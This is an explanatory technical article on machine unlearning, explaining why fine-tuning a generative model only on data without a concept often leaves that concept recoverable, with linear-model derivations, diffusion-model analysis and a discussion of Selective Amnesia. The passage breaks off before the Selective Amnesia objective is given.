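# Why fine-tuning a generative model on data without a concept often fails to remove the concept

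## What it means to remove a concept from a generative model

A generative model produces new text, images or sound resembling the examples in its training data. Most current ones are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers sometimes want to remove something a trained model can produce, such as a living person's face, an artist's style, nude images or knowledge useful for making a weapon. One way is to continue training the model on data that excludes that thing. This often fails, though how often depends partly on what counts as removal, and researchers disagree about that.

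### How a model acquires its abilities

A generative model assigns a probability to every output it could produce. A generator of handwritten digits gives high probability to images that look like digits and almost none to television static. It generates an image by drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the examples in the dataset more probable. For each example, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which is the direction and size of the weight change that would make the example more probable, and moves the weights a small step in that direction. The gradient is zero where the model already fits the example.

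Most generators also take a condition, such as a label ("0") or a prompt ("a portrait of a sailor"). In *Selective Amnesia*, Heng and Soh (2023) write p(x | θ, c) for the probability that a model with weights θ outputs x under condition c. They describe training as finding the θ that maximizes the average logarithm of this probability over the training pairs. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, do this indirectly. They start from random noise and remove it over many steps. At each step the network estimates the noise, which amounts to estimating the score, the direction in which a noisy sample should move to become more probable.

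Pretraining fits a network with random initial weights to a broad dataset. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights, usually on a narrower dataset, to suit the model to some task. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that the usual side effect of narrow training is that it can impair what the model could do before. Catastrophic forgetting is the unintended loss of an old ability when a network trains on something new. It happens because the old and new tasks share weights, and nothing in the new data keeps those weights at their old values. Most research on the subject tries to prevent forgetting. Heng and Soh instead tried to cause it, starting from a model that can generate A and B and looking for weights that generate only B.

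A developer who fine-tunes a model on data without a concept and expects the concept to fade is relying on catastrophic forgetting to remove it. Luo and colleagues caution that a drop in some measure of a model's output does not imply that the information behind the lost behaviour is gone from its internal representations, and this applies here too.

### Retain-only fine-tuning

Take a generator that has trained on labelled pictures of all ten handwritten digits and draws any of them on request. Its owner wants it to forget the digit 0. The original dataset splits into the omitted data, which are all the pictures of a 0, and the retained data, which are the pictures of 1 to 9. Retain-only fine-tuning means continuing to train the existing generator on the retained data alone. Some papers call it naive deletion, vanilla fine-tuning or simply FT. Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025),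 in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, give its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, for a diffusion model:

L(θ) = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², with x drawn from the retained data

Here ε is random noise, x_t is the image x after mixing with that noise up to step t, and ε_θ(x_t, t) is the network's estimate of the noise. The average is over retained images, noise and steps, so it includes no images of a 0.

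Fine-tuning a model on data without the concept is cheap. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) observe in *Unstable Unlearning* that training a text-to-image model from scratch is expensive enough that developers often prefer to update an existing one incrementally. The owner also needs no examples of the unwanted concept, which helps when possessing them is illegal or when nobody kept them. The main attraction is that the method seems to imitate retraining from scratch, in which the owner deletes the unwanted data and trains a new network, from random weights, on the rest. The resulting model is the retrained reference model, which some papers call the oracle or the gold standard.

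Retraining and retain-only fine-tuning minimise the same loss but start from different weights. The starting point matters because a large network has many settings of its weights that fit the pictures of 1 to 9 equally well, and some of those settings also draw a perfect 0. The original generator is already close to one of these, so fine-tuning on the retained data changes it little. A freshly initialised network cannot draw anything, and it is never trained on a 0. Explicit unlearning instead uses a loss that acts on the concept itself, either by lowering its likelihood or by giving the label 0 a new target such as random noise.

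### Four standards of removal

The weakest standard for removing a concept is that the new training data doesn't contain it. The owner of the digit generator can meet this standard by deleting the folder of 0s, but that doesn't change the model's weights, so the generator may still draw 0s as well as before. Even this standard can be hard to meet with a real dataset. Heng and Soh call filtering billions of images a challenge in itself, and one 0 misfiled among the 6s is enough to violate the standard.

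A more demanding test checks the model's default output, which is what it produces from a plain label or prompt with no extra help towards the concept. The owner samples the model many times with the label 0, samples it with the other labels too, and uses a classifier to count the zeros. The test can miss rare zeros by chance. A generator that draws a 0 once in a thousand attempts on average will produce none in a thousand samples about 37% of the time.

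The larger gap is between default output and producible output, which is what the model can still produce given a suitable prompt, starting point or small amount of further training. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to test for producible output in image generators. A tester can use optimisation to search for an input that elicits the concept, mask part of a picture and let the model fill it in, have the model finish a half-finished image from the original model, or add extra noise during sampling so that the process explores more widely. The digit generator might produce a 6 for the label 0, yet turn a blurred ring supplied halfway through sampling into a clean 0. The paper distinguishes between a model that can still generate a concept but is steered away from it and a model that can no longer generate it. A sensible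 picture of something else does not show which case applies, because a diffusion model also produces a sensible picture when the prompt is a string of random letters.

Another definition of removal requires the model to behave like a reference model retrained without the concept. The owner trains a second generator from random weights on the digits 1 to 9, then compares the images the two produce for each label, the probability each assigns to real pictures of a 0, and how each responds to the blurred ring. A generator that returns a black square for the label 0 passes the test of default output but fails this one unless the reference also returns black squares. It is not obvious what the reference should return for the label 0. Alberti and colleagues hold that a model that has forgotten 0 should draw digits from 1 to 9 when given that label, but what a particular network does with a label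 absent from its training depends partly on its design and its random initial weights.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give a strict definition of removal. Training is partly random, for instance in the initial weights and the order of the examples, so retraining yields a distribution of possible models rather than one. Removal is exact when the procedure yields the same distribution as retraining, and approximate when the distance between the two distributions, on a chosen measure, stays within a set tolerance. A common criterion comes from differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a single record may affect a result. The probability of any set of outcomes under one procedure must be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ, and vice versa. Small ε and δ mean a close match. Yoon and colleagues allow the comparison to use either the models' weights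 or only their behaviour, and this choice matters a good deal.

The strongest standard is that nobody can bring the concept back by prompts or by brief training. If the model's weights followed exactly the distribution that retraining without the concept yields, the model would meet this standard as well as a retrained model does. Matching the retrained model's outputs doesn't guarantee this, because a network's response to further training depends on its weights, and very different weights can give the same output. Suppose the darkness of the ring that the generator draws for the label 0 is the product a × b of two weights, where b carries the ability to draw a ring and a switches it on. If a = 0, the output is the same whether b is 1 or 0.1, with no ring in either case. One small training step on a picture of a 0 then changes a in proportion to b and leaves b unchanged, so the ring comes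 back a hundred times as dark with b = 1 as with b = 0.1.

Whichever standard the owner adopts, the generator must still draw the digits 1 to 9; otherwise, a model that outputs only noise would count as a success. Researchers often check image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones; lower is better.

### The relearning test

The strongest standard, that further training cannot bring the concept back, is impossible to meet literally. Any generator capable of learning digits, including the retrained reference model, will learn to draw a 0 if trained on enough 0s. In a relearning test, the tester instead trains the model briefly and checks whether the concept returns faster than it does in the retrained reference model. A faster return suggests that the weights still held some information about the concept.

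Papers measure relearning in different ways. *Fast-NTK* (2023) counts how many passes through the omitted data a classifier needs before its loss on that data falls below 0.05, up to a limit of 100. For image generators, *UNO* (2025) compares the altered model with the retrained one by the share of samples that a classifier assigns to the forgotten class after a fixed number of updates. The calculation also includes the shares before the first update, to account for the classifier's mistakes. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) repeat the training at several learning rates, which set the size of each weight step. They record the worst case because a single badly chosen rate can make a model look more resistant than it is.

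In those versions the tester trains on the concept itself. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a variant that uses harmless data, where a retrained model ideally would not recover the target at all. If the digit generator starts drawing zeros again after further training on 1s and 7s, it is unlikely to have learned the shape from those images. Suriyakumar and colleagues call the return of an erased concept after fine-tuning on unrelated images "concept resurgence". Retain-only fine-tuning also trains on concept-free data, so the same kind of data can be used both to try to remove a concept and to test whether a removal worked.

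A relearning curve means little without the curve of a reference model trained without the concept's data. A generator that can draw 6s and 9s will learn to draw a 0 quickly even if it has never seen one, because it can already draw most of the strokes. Yoon and colleagues argue that the goal is to match what training without the data would have produced, so a model that relearns the concept much more slowly than the reference also misses that goal.

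### Removing data and removing a concept

The retrained model is the natural standard for removing the influence of particular training examples. Suppose one of the people who handwrote the digits withdraws consent, and the owner must remove the influence of that person's fifty zeros from the generator. A model retrained without those fifty still draws excellent zeros because it learned from everyone else's. A generator that matches it has removed that person's data as well as anyone could ask, but it has not removed the concept of 0.

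Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, separate removing data from removing a concept. Let D be the full training set, S the examples that somebody has asked to remove, and S_full every example in D of the concept that S illustrates. Untraining, their term for removing data, aims at a model trained on D without S. Unlearning, their term for removing the concept, aims at a model trained on D without S_full. Yoon and colleagues instead want "machine unlearning" to mean only data removal, with words such as suppression, editing or alignment covering the rest.

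Both aims coincide when S contains every example of the concept. This is true of the digit generator, where a label marks all the zeros, but it makes removal look simpler than it often is. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) ask what one would have to leave out to retrain a model without "Spiderman". Leaving out the copyrighted images one can find may miss photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Leaving out everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far more than intended. Each choice produces a different reference model, so "behaves like the retrained model" has no fixed meaning until someone decides which examples to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues accept a similar limit for general abilities such as edge detection, which may arise from many different examples with no natural subset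 to leave out.

A further objection is that, even where the concept's boundary is clear, a retrained model may still produce the concept, because generative models generalise beyond their examples. *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs* (2022), on an older family of image generators, gives a one-dimensional case. The unwanted region is everything at or beyond 1.5 in either direction, and retraining without the points in that region does not stop the model from assigning probability to it. The paper uses "redaction" for the stricter aim of giving the region no probability. *Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models* (2023) uses the word whether or not the undesirable samples were ever in the training set, and if they were not, retraining has nothing to omit. The digit generator could have the same problem, since a reference model that has never seen a 0 might still draw an untidy 6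 that any reader would take for a 0.

Yoon and colleagues reply that this is not a failure of data removal. They argue that a correctly treated model should be able to produce an output that the retained data support, and that a developer who wants that output never to appear is pursuing a policy, which should be named and tested separately. They are right about the vocabulary, but the distinction offers little to an owner who wants a model that generates no zeros.

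Retraining the largest models to obtain a reference is often too expensive. Yoon and colleagues suggest stand-ins, such as a smaller-scale retraining study or the strongest version of the model saved before it was trained on the disputed data, provided that the researcher states what the stand-in fails to capture.

The retrained reference model is a fair benchmark for retain-only fine-tuning even when the boundary of a concept is disputed. Retain-only fine-tuning is meant to imitate retraining on the same retained data, and one can check whether it does so wherever the boundary is drawn. The owner has to test separately and directly whether retraining itself would have been enough.

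## A linear model that fine-tuning leaves unchanged

Linear regression is the simplest setting in which to compare retain-only fine-tuning with retraining, because there is a formula for the final weights of each. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, derived both formulas for a model with more weights than training examples and found that fine-tuning on the retained data doesn't change the weights.

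A linear model predicts a number from an input x, a list of numbers called features. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, giving the prediction x·w. The loss is the average squared difference between predictions and targets. An overparameterised model has more weights than examples, so many settings of the weights usually fit every example exactly. Ding and colleagues assume that one true set of weights, w*, generated all the targets without noise, so at least one exact fit exists.

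### Three training problems

Training ends at one particular exact fit. The gradient of the squared error on an example is a multiple of that example's input, so every step moves the weights along the training inputs and leaves them alone in all other directions. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, use a known consequence of this: gradient descent that runs to convergence stops at the exact fit nearest to its starting point. Ding and colleagues can therefore write each kind of training as a search for the nearest fit:

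- Original training: w_o is the w with the smallest length ‖w‖ that fits all the data.
- Fine-tuning: w_t is the w with the smallest distance ‖w − w_o‖ that fits the retained data, or whatever part of it the fine-tuning uses.
- Retraining: w_g is the w with the smallest length ‖w‖ that fits the retained data.

The original weights w_o already fit the retained data, because those data were part of the original training set. The nearest fit to w_o is therefore w_o itself.

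The paper reaches the same result through projections:

w_t = (I − P_t) w_o + P_t w*ʳ

Here P_t projects a weight vector onto the span of the fine-tuning inputs, I − P_t gives the remaining part, and w*ʳ is the part of the true weights that belongs to the retained features. Fine-tuning keeps the part of the old weights orthogonal to the fine-tuning inputs and replaces the rest with values that fit the retained targets. The old weights already had those values, so w_t = w_o.

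Theorem 1 covers the case where retained and omitted examples have no features in common. The fine-tuned model has zero loss on both sets. The retrained model has zero loss on the retained data, but its weights for the omitted features stay at zero, so it predicts 0 for every omitted example and its loss there is the average squared target. Theorem 2 lets the two sets share features. The fine-tuned model again has zero loss on both, but the retrained model's loss on the omitted data now depends on how well the weights it learned for the shared features predict the omitted targets. The overlap affects only the retrained model, because the nearest-fit argument for the fine-tuned model holds however many features the two sets share.

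### A worked example

Suppose a model has three weights and two training examples. The retained example is x_r = (1, 1, 0) with target 2, and the omitted example is x_f = (0, 1, 1) with target 3. They share the middle feature. The weights with the smallest Euclidean norm that fit both examples are (1/3, 5/3, 4/3).

The model already predicts the retained example correctly (1/3 + 5/3 = 2), so the error and gradient are zero and fine-tuning on that example leaves the weights unchanged. The prediction for the omitted example remains 3, the target the owner wanted the model to lose. Retraining from (0, 0, 0) on only the retained example moves the weights along (1, 1, 0) until they reach (1, 1, 0). The retrained model predicts 1 for the omitted example, entirely because of the middle feature, which both examples share.

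The outcome changes if the retained example has a new target of 4. The old weights then give an error of 2, and fine-tuning adds (1, 1, 0) to them.

| Training | Weights | Prediction for x_r | Prediction for x_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, on both examples | (1/3, 5/3, 4/3) | 2 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning on x_r, target 2 | (1/3, 5/3, 4/3) | 2 | 3 |
| Retraining on x_r, target 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
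| Fine-tuning on x_r, target 4 | (4/3, 8/3, 4/3) | 4 | 4 |
| Retraining on x_r, target 4 | (2, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 |

With the new target, the model no longer predicts 3 for the omitted example, so it has forgotten in the ordinary sense. But it has moved further from the retrained model, which would predict 2. The error on the retained example determines the direction of the change, and that error does not depend on what the owner wants removed.

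### When networks forget

Ding and colleagues remark that their result seems to conflict with catastrophic forgetting. The example resolves the conflict. When a linear model trains to convergence on one new example x_r, its prediction for another example x_f changes by

(x_f · x_r / ‖x_r‖²) × (target of x_r − old prediction for x_r)

The first factor measures how much the two inputs share, and the second is the error on the new data. With the target at 4, the factors are 1/2 and 2, so the drift is 1. If either factor is zero, there is no drift.

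Studies of catastrophic forgetting usually train a model on tasks one after another, so the second task is new to the model and its error is large. If the linear model trains on the same two examples in sequence, starting from zero with x_f, it first reaches (0, 3/2, 3/2). It then predicts 3/2 for x_r, where the target is 2, and correcting this error raises its prediction for x_f from 3 to 3.25. In retain-only fine-tuning, the model has already trained on the fine-tuning data, so no error remains to correct.

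Evron and colleagues prove a general version for two tasks that a single set of weights can fit. They measure the overlap between the tasks by principal angles, which compare the directions that the two sets of inputs span. Training on the second task leaves the first intact, whatever the targets, exactly when every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees. If all the angles are 90 degrees, the two sets of inputs share no directions. The angles are all 0 when the inputs of one task span only directions that the other's inputs also span. This is true of retain-only fine-tuning because the retained examples are a subset of the original data. After one pass through both tasks, worst-case forgetting is greatest at 45 degrees.

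Whether neural networks follow the same curve is less settled. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) cites evidence that networks forget most when tasks are moderately similar, but also theoretical bounds suggesting that forgetting is worse for dissimilar tasks.

### Many models fit the retained data

In the worked example, every weight vector of the form (1 + s, 1 − s, t) predicts 2 for the retained example. Its prediction for the omitted example is 1 − s + t, which can be any number. A model with zero loss on the retained data can therefore recall the omitted example perfectly, give the retrained model's answer, or give a nonsensical one.

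Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, argue that this undermines a common definition of successful removal, which is minimising the retained loss. In an underparameterised model, which has too few weights to fit everything, that loss has a single minimum, and reaching it gives the same result as retraining. An overparameterised model has many minima, and the original model is one of them, even though it may contain information about the omitted data. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) also notes that the minimum is not unique for nonconvex models such as neural networks, and it compares a model's outputs with those of the retrained model instead of relying on the loss.

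A linear model with one weight, w, illustrates the underparameterised case. Both inputs are 1, the retained target is 2 and the omitted target is 3. The least-squares fit to both examples is w = 2.5. Fine-tuning on the retained example moves w to 2, and so does retraining on that example from any starting point. Fine-tuning therefore removes the omitted example's influence completely. This works because the model could not fit both examples, so training on both left an error on the retained one that fine-tuning could correct.

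For the overparameterised case, Block and colleagues propose a tighter definition of the correct model as the simplest one that fits the retained data, for instance the one with the smallest weights. For a linear model, they show how to compute it from the old weights using only the retained inputs. In the worked example, the part of the old weights at right angles to (1, 1, 0) is (−2/3, 2/3, 4/3), and subtracting it leaves (1, 1, 0), the retrained answer. The owner doesn't need the omitted examples for this, but does need a rule for choosing among exact fits, because they all have the same retained loss.

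Overparameterised linear models can also end with different weights when they train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, as Yu, He and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. If the owner then raises the loss on the omitted data by gradient ascent, the two models' predictions diverge exponentially with the number of steps, so they cannot both match one retrained model. The theorem covers only methods that rely on gradients from the omitted data alone, so it does not directly apply to retain-only fine-tuning, although that fine-tuning would start from the same differences in weights.

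### A test on an image classifier

Ding and colleagues also ran retain-only fine-tuning on a neural network, a ResNet-18 that sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They trained it for 182 epochs, or passes through the data, then fine-tuned it for 10 more without one of the classes. Their main measure is unlearning accuracy, the fraction of the omitted training images that the model gets wrong.

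The retrained network misclassified all the omitted images, as one would expect of a classifier that never trained on their label. The fine-tuned network misclassified only 8.36 per cent of them on average over five runs. It classified 99.92 per cent of the retained images correctly, and its test accuracy was 94.41 per cent, compared with 94.81 per cent for the retrained network. Fine-tuning took about 2.5 minutes and retraining 82.

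Two column labels are swapped in the paper's opening table, which makes it seem to contradict this. The table lists 40.76 per cent as the fine-tuned network's accuracy on the retained data, and 99.92 under a membership inference test, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether particular images were in its training set. A fuller table later in the paper has these two numbers the other way round. The later table must be right, since a network that had lost most of its accuracy on the retained images could hardly score 94 per cent on the test images.

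The paper also reports a test that omits randomly chosen images instead of a class. Unlearning accuracy was 0.18 per cent for fine-tuning and only 5.80 per cent for retraining. The low score for retraining is not a failure, because this test removes data rather than a concept.

These results fit the theory without proving it. The theory predicts an unlearning accuracy of exactly zero, but the network forgot some of the class. Unlearning accuracy also depends only on the network's default output, so it can't show whether the network retained anything about the images it got wrong.

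Ding and colleagues propose to fix the linear model by setting the weights for features found only in the omitted data to zero before fine-tuning. This matches retraining when the omitted and retained data share no features. When they share some, a difference remains that may not be negligible, although Ding and colleagues call it so. In the worked example, the fix gives the weights (1/3, 5/3, 0), which still fit the retained example but predict 5/3 for the omitted one, whereas retraining predicts 1. The version they tested on CIFAR-10 reached an unlearning accuracy of 99.98 per cent, but it also trained the model to give the omitted images random wrong labels. It was therefore explicit unlearning, and the result doesn't show how much setting weights to zero contributed.

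### How far the assumptions carry

A model with more weights than examples can usually fit even noisy targets exactly, so fine-tuning still has no error to correct. Noise invalidates the argument only when the model has too few weights to fit it. Ding and colleagues' simulation is close to that boundary. It has 40 examples and 40 features, and in the version without shared features, the 30 retained examples use only 20 of the features, so an exact fit is possible only because the targets have no noise.

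The result depends mainly on the assumption of an exact fit. In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) make the standard assumption in this kind of theory that the gradient of every example is zero at the trained weights. At the minimum of any smooth training loss, the gradients are only guaranteed to sum to zero over the whole dataset. The total gradient of the retained examples is then equal and opposite to that of the omitted ones, so the first fine-tuning step computed on all the retained data goes in the same direction as a step that deliberately raises the loss on the omitted data. In the one-weight model at w = 2.5, the two gradients are 1 and −1. The size of these gradients depends on how badly the model fits and how much data the owner leaves out. If the omitted examples are 1 per cent of the dataset, the average retained gradient is about a hundredth the size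 of the average omitted one. An imperfect fit may explain part of the 8 per cent in the CIFAR-10 test.

The zero-update argument also holds for nonlinear models. Block and colleagues prove that if a model fits every training example exactly, the loss gradients are zero at its weights, so methods that update the weights using those gradients change them only by any random noise they add. The gradients from the omitted data are also zero, so gradient ascent on that data fails too.

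Real networks stop short of this point, but experiments on them show a similar resistance to change. Block and colleagues trained a small network on points from a sine curve mixed with other points fixed at 1.5. They then trained it on the sine points alone and measured the largest gap between its output and the curve. The median gap over 20 trials was 3.38 after 10 epochs of this further training, 1.85 after 100 and 1.58 after 1,000, so the network changed slowly and kept much of the distortion. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, varied the width of several image classifiers and counted a network as overparameterised if its training error was below 0.1 per cent. They could make such networks stop giving the labels of 1,000 chosen examples only with methods that used those examples. The one method they tried that used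 only retained data, which also penalises large weights, was not enough.

In principle, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, breaks this result. The retained examples hold some parts of the weights in place, but the part they don't affect shrinks towards zero. In the worked example that part is (−2/3, 2/3, 4/3), and without it the model is almost the retrained one. But the shrinking is slow. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, which are ordinary values for image classifiers, 3,500 steps remove less than 2 per cent of it, and the prediction for the omitted example falls from 3 to about 2.97. Halving it would take around 140,000 steps. A penalty on large weights also helped in the sine experiment, where it reduced the median gap after 1,000 epochs from 1.58 to 1.29, although results varied widely between trials. *Forgetting Has Neighbors*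 (2026) starts from a model whose owner has first trained the omitted examples towards random labels. Fine-tuning on all the retained data with a vanishingly small weight decay can then restore agreement with a retrained model on the retained examples, but this doesn't guarantee agreement on other inputs near the omitted ones.

The linear model differs from a generative model mainly because a regression model can give the right answer for one input without giving up anything on another, whereas a generative model's probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose a very simple generator has one adjustable score for each of the ten digits and draws each digit with probability 1/10. Training it on the digits 1 to 9 makes those nine more probable, so 0 must become less probable. Each step lowers the score for 0 in proportion to its current probability, so 0 becomes steadily less likely although no training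 example is a 0. A generator that takes a label is closer to the regression model because it has a separate set of probabilities for each label. Once the zeros are removed, the retained data contain no example with the label 0, so training can change what the generator draws for that label only through weights that the labels share.

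## An image model whose class label disappears from the data

CIFAR-10, the photograph collection from the classifier test above, has ten classes, including airplanes, automobiles and birds. Suppose a diffusion model has been trained on all ten and generates images of whichever class the user names. Its owner wants it to forget airplanes and continues training it on only the other nine classes. Users can still ask for the label "airplane", but it no longer appears in the training data.

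### The loss has no term for the missing label

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, write the training loss of a conditional diffusion model as the diffusion loss given earlier, with the label c as an extra input to the network and the average taken over pairs of an image and its label. Grouping the pairs by label turns the average into a weighted sum:

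L(θ) = Σ_c (N_c / N) × L_c(θ)

Here N is the number of images, N_c is the number with label c, and L_c is the average loss on those. In the original training, the sum has ten terms, each with weight 1/10, because CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of each class. In retain-only fine-tuning, it has nine terms, each with weight 1/9, and none for airplanes. Two models that draw the other nine classes identically therefore have the same loss, even if one generates a perfect airplane for the label "airplane" and the other generates static.

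The nine remaining terms don't remove airplanes either, because a labelled generator has a separate set of probabilities for each label. Heng and Soh make this precise in a lemma. They measure how badly a model fits a class by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q), the average of log(p/q) over samples from p, which is zero when the distributions p and q are the same and positive otherwise. If the divergence averaged over all the classes is zero, it must be zero for each class, because it is never negative. They apply this to the class they want to remove, but it also holds for the classes they keep. As in the linear model, fine-tuning therefore can't improve a model that already fits the whole dataset perfectly.

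### The label's own weights

Many class-conditional generators store the labels in a lookup table, with one row of learned numbers per label. When a user asks for an airplane, the model passes the airplane row to the layers that draw the image. Other designs can be equivalent to a lookup table. Heng and Soh's digit generator receives the label as a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in the position of the requested digit and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying that list by the next layer's weights selects the set of weights for that digit.

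During fine-tuning on nine classes, the model never uses the airplane row, so the gradient for that row is zero at every step, however badly the model fits the retained data. In the linear model, the gradient was zero only because the model already fitted that data.

The row can still change through weight decay. AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, applies the decay separately from the gradient, shrinking the row at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.01, each step multiplies the row by 0.999999. After 10,000 steps the row has shrunk by about 1 per cent (0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.99) and still points in the same direction. Halving it would take about 693,000 steps.

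The older algorithm Adam can behave very differently when the owner adds the decay to the gradient. Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size. The decay is the only gradient for the airplane row, so even though it is small, each number in the row moves towards zero by roughly the learning rate at every step. Over 10,000 steps these moves add up to about 1, enough to bring numbers of that size close to zero. Yuan and colleagues note that a vector of zeros usually stands for "no label". In a model built that way, an airplane row near zero would make the generator draw from all the classes it knows. The choice of optimiser could therefore determine whether the model still generates airplanes when given the airplane label.

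### Weights that all the labels share

Every other layer serves all ten labels and receives gradients from the retained images. Even in a well-fitted diffusion model, the gradient for a single example is not zero, because no model can recover the exact noise from a noisy image and some loss always remains. These gradients average to nearly zero, but the shared weights still drift slightly from one batch to the next. Later batches correct changes that harm the retained classes, but not changes that harm only airplanes. The generated airplanes may therefore get worse or stay good for a long time, depending on the learning rate, the number of steps and how much the classes have in common.

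Shared weights can also work in the omitted class's favour. Most conditional diffusion models use classifier-free guidance, a technique that exaggerates the effect of the label. During training the model sometimes gets an image without its label, 10 per cent of the time in Heng and Soh's CIFAR-10 model. When it generates an image, it estimates the noise both with the label and without it, and combines the two:

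ε̂ = ε_θ(no label) + β × (ε_θ(label) − ε_θ(no label))

When β is above 1, guidance pushes the result past the estimate with the label, further from the estimate without it. Retain-only fine-tuning trains the no-label estimate on the nine remaining classes. If this moves the no-label estimate away from airplanes, the gap between the two estimates widens, and guidance pushes harder towards airplanes when a user asks for one. This effect follows from the formula, but I know of no measurement of its size.

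### Text prompts

A text-to-image model has no separate row for each concept. Stable Diffusion v1.4 passes the prompt through CLIP, a separately trained text encoder, and feeds the resulting vectors to its image layers. Yuan and colleagues keep the encoder frozen in their experiments with such a model, so it produces a meaningful vector for "Van Gogh style" even if no fine-tuning prompt contains those words. That vector resembles the ones for other painters, and the layers that use it continue to train on those painters. The output for an omitted phrase is therefore more likely to change than a row that only one label uses. A model retrained without Van Gogh would also receive an informative vector and might generate an image in a related style.

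Heng and Soh found that changing a model's output for one prompt can also change its output for related prompts. They trained Stable Diffusion to respond to prompts naming Angelina Jolie with images of an ordinary middle-aged woman or a clown. The output also changed for a prompt about the film *Maleficent*, in which she stars, that didn't name her. Images of celebrities with similar attributes changed slightly too.

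### Measurements of retain-only fine-tuning

The obvious test is to fine-tune a ten-class generator on nine of its classes and count how often the missing class's label still produces images of that class. Yuan and colleagues leave this test out of their CIFAR-10 comparison, and Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) leave it out of *BARRIER*, where they erase the airplane class from a diffusion model.

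*PruneForget* (Tai, Zheng and Yeh, 2026) comes closest, but it also shrinks the model. One of its baselines takes a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, deletes 30 per cent of the channels in each layer, and fine-tunes the rest with no unlearning loss. Averaged over five classes, a classifier failed to recognise the unwanted class in 97.94 per cent of the images generated for its label, compared with 98.39 per cent for a model retrained without the class and then pruned in the same way. This suggests that the fine-tuning data excluded the class, since the model would presumably have kept generating it otherwise. The baseline took about 6 hours, compared with 111 for the retrained model.

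Pruning probably contributed a great deal to this apparent success of retain-only fine-tuning. It cut the model from 36 million weights to 14 million, which damages the drawing of every class. Fine-tuning then had large errors to correct on the nine retained classes, but no images of the tenth with which to repair it. Classifiers show a similar contrast. Ding and colleagues' fine-tuned network still recognised most of the omitted CIFAR-10 images, and Miksa and colleagues list an error rate of 31.69 per cent for the same kind of network. When Tai and colleagues removed half the channels from such a network, it misclassified all the omitted images. They also trained for much longer, with 100 epochs before the pruning and 100 after it, against Ding and colleagues' 10, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pruning from that of longer training.

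### What the missing label should produce

In a retrained reference model with a lookup table, the airplane row keeps its random initial values, apart from any weight decay, while the network learns to use the other nine. What the model draws for "airplane" depends on where that row lies relative to the others. The owner could also delete the row, leaving the model unable to respond to that label. Miksa and colleagues list a retrained model whose images for the airplane label were never recognised as airplanes by a classifier, but this result doesn't show what the model drew instead. Heng and Soh also trained nine-class models, but only to compare image quality on the retained classes, and they report no figures for the missing label.

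Without a clear reference, researchers choose for themselves what the model should generate for the removed class. Heng and Soh use noise for simple classes. Alberti and colleagues want a digit generator to produce one of the remaining digits. Yuan and colleagues define the goal as the original model's output without the unwanted images. Miksa and colleagues accept either noise or a safe substitute, and their own model generates automobiles for "airplane". Noise makes the removal obvious, a substitute keeps the product usable, and generating the remaining classes comes closest to the goal of data removal.

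What the model draws in place of the removed class affects its score. Heng and Soh use a classifier's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, which for ten classes is at most 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10). A model that generates noise for "airplane" should score near the maximum. A model that generates a perfect automobile would score near zero, like the original model, although it no longer draws airplanes.

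### Selective Amnesia and the substitute target

The direct remedy is to pair the label "airplane" with noise, or with pictures of something else, and train on those pairs along with the retained data. This restores the missing loss term, so the label's row receives gradients again and the model has a target output for the label. The method is explicit unlearning, though it needs no pictures of the unwanted class.

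Heng and Soh reached this remedy in 2023 after trying to lower the likelihood of the unwanted images. Variational autoencoders, which they used for digits, and diffusion models give only a lower bound on the likelihood, and lowering that bound does not necessarily lower the likelihood itself. When they tried lowering the bound for the digit 0, the model still drew zeros and the other digits got much worse.

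Their Theorem 1 shows why a substitute works. Let p be the true distribution of images for the unwanted label, and let q be any different distribution. Let θ* be weights that fit the original data exactly, and θ_q the weights that best fit q for that label. Then, for images x drawn from p,

average of log p(x | θ_q) ≤ average of log p(x | θ*)

The inequality holds because θ* reproduces p exactly, so the left side minus the right side equals −D(p‖p_q), where p_q is the distribution that the model with weights θ_q produces, and a divergence is never negative. If the model learns q exactly, the average log-likelihood of the real images falls by D(p‖q). A substitute that differs more from the real images therefore lowers their likelihood further, which is why Heng and Soh chose uniform noise.

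The theorem compares two finished models and does not cover the training steps between them or the other terms in the full loss. A model with a lower average likelihood for a concept can also still draw that concept often. If q is an even mixture of real zeros and noise, the average log-likelihood of real zeros falls by log 2, about 0.69, as the theorem requires, but half the images for the label 0 are still zeros.

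The full Selective Amnesia objective, which training maximises, has three parts:

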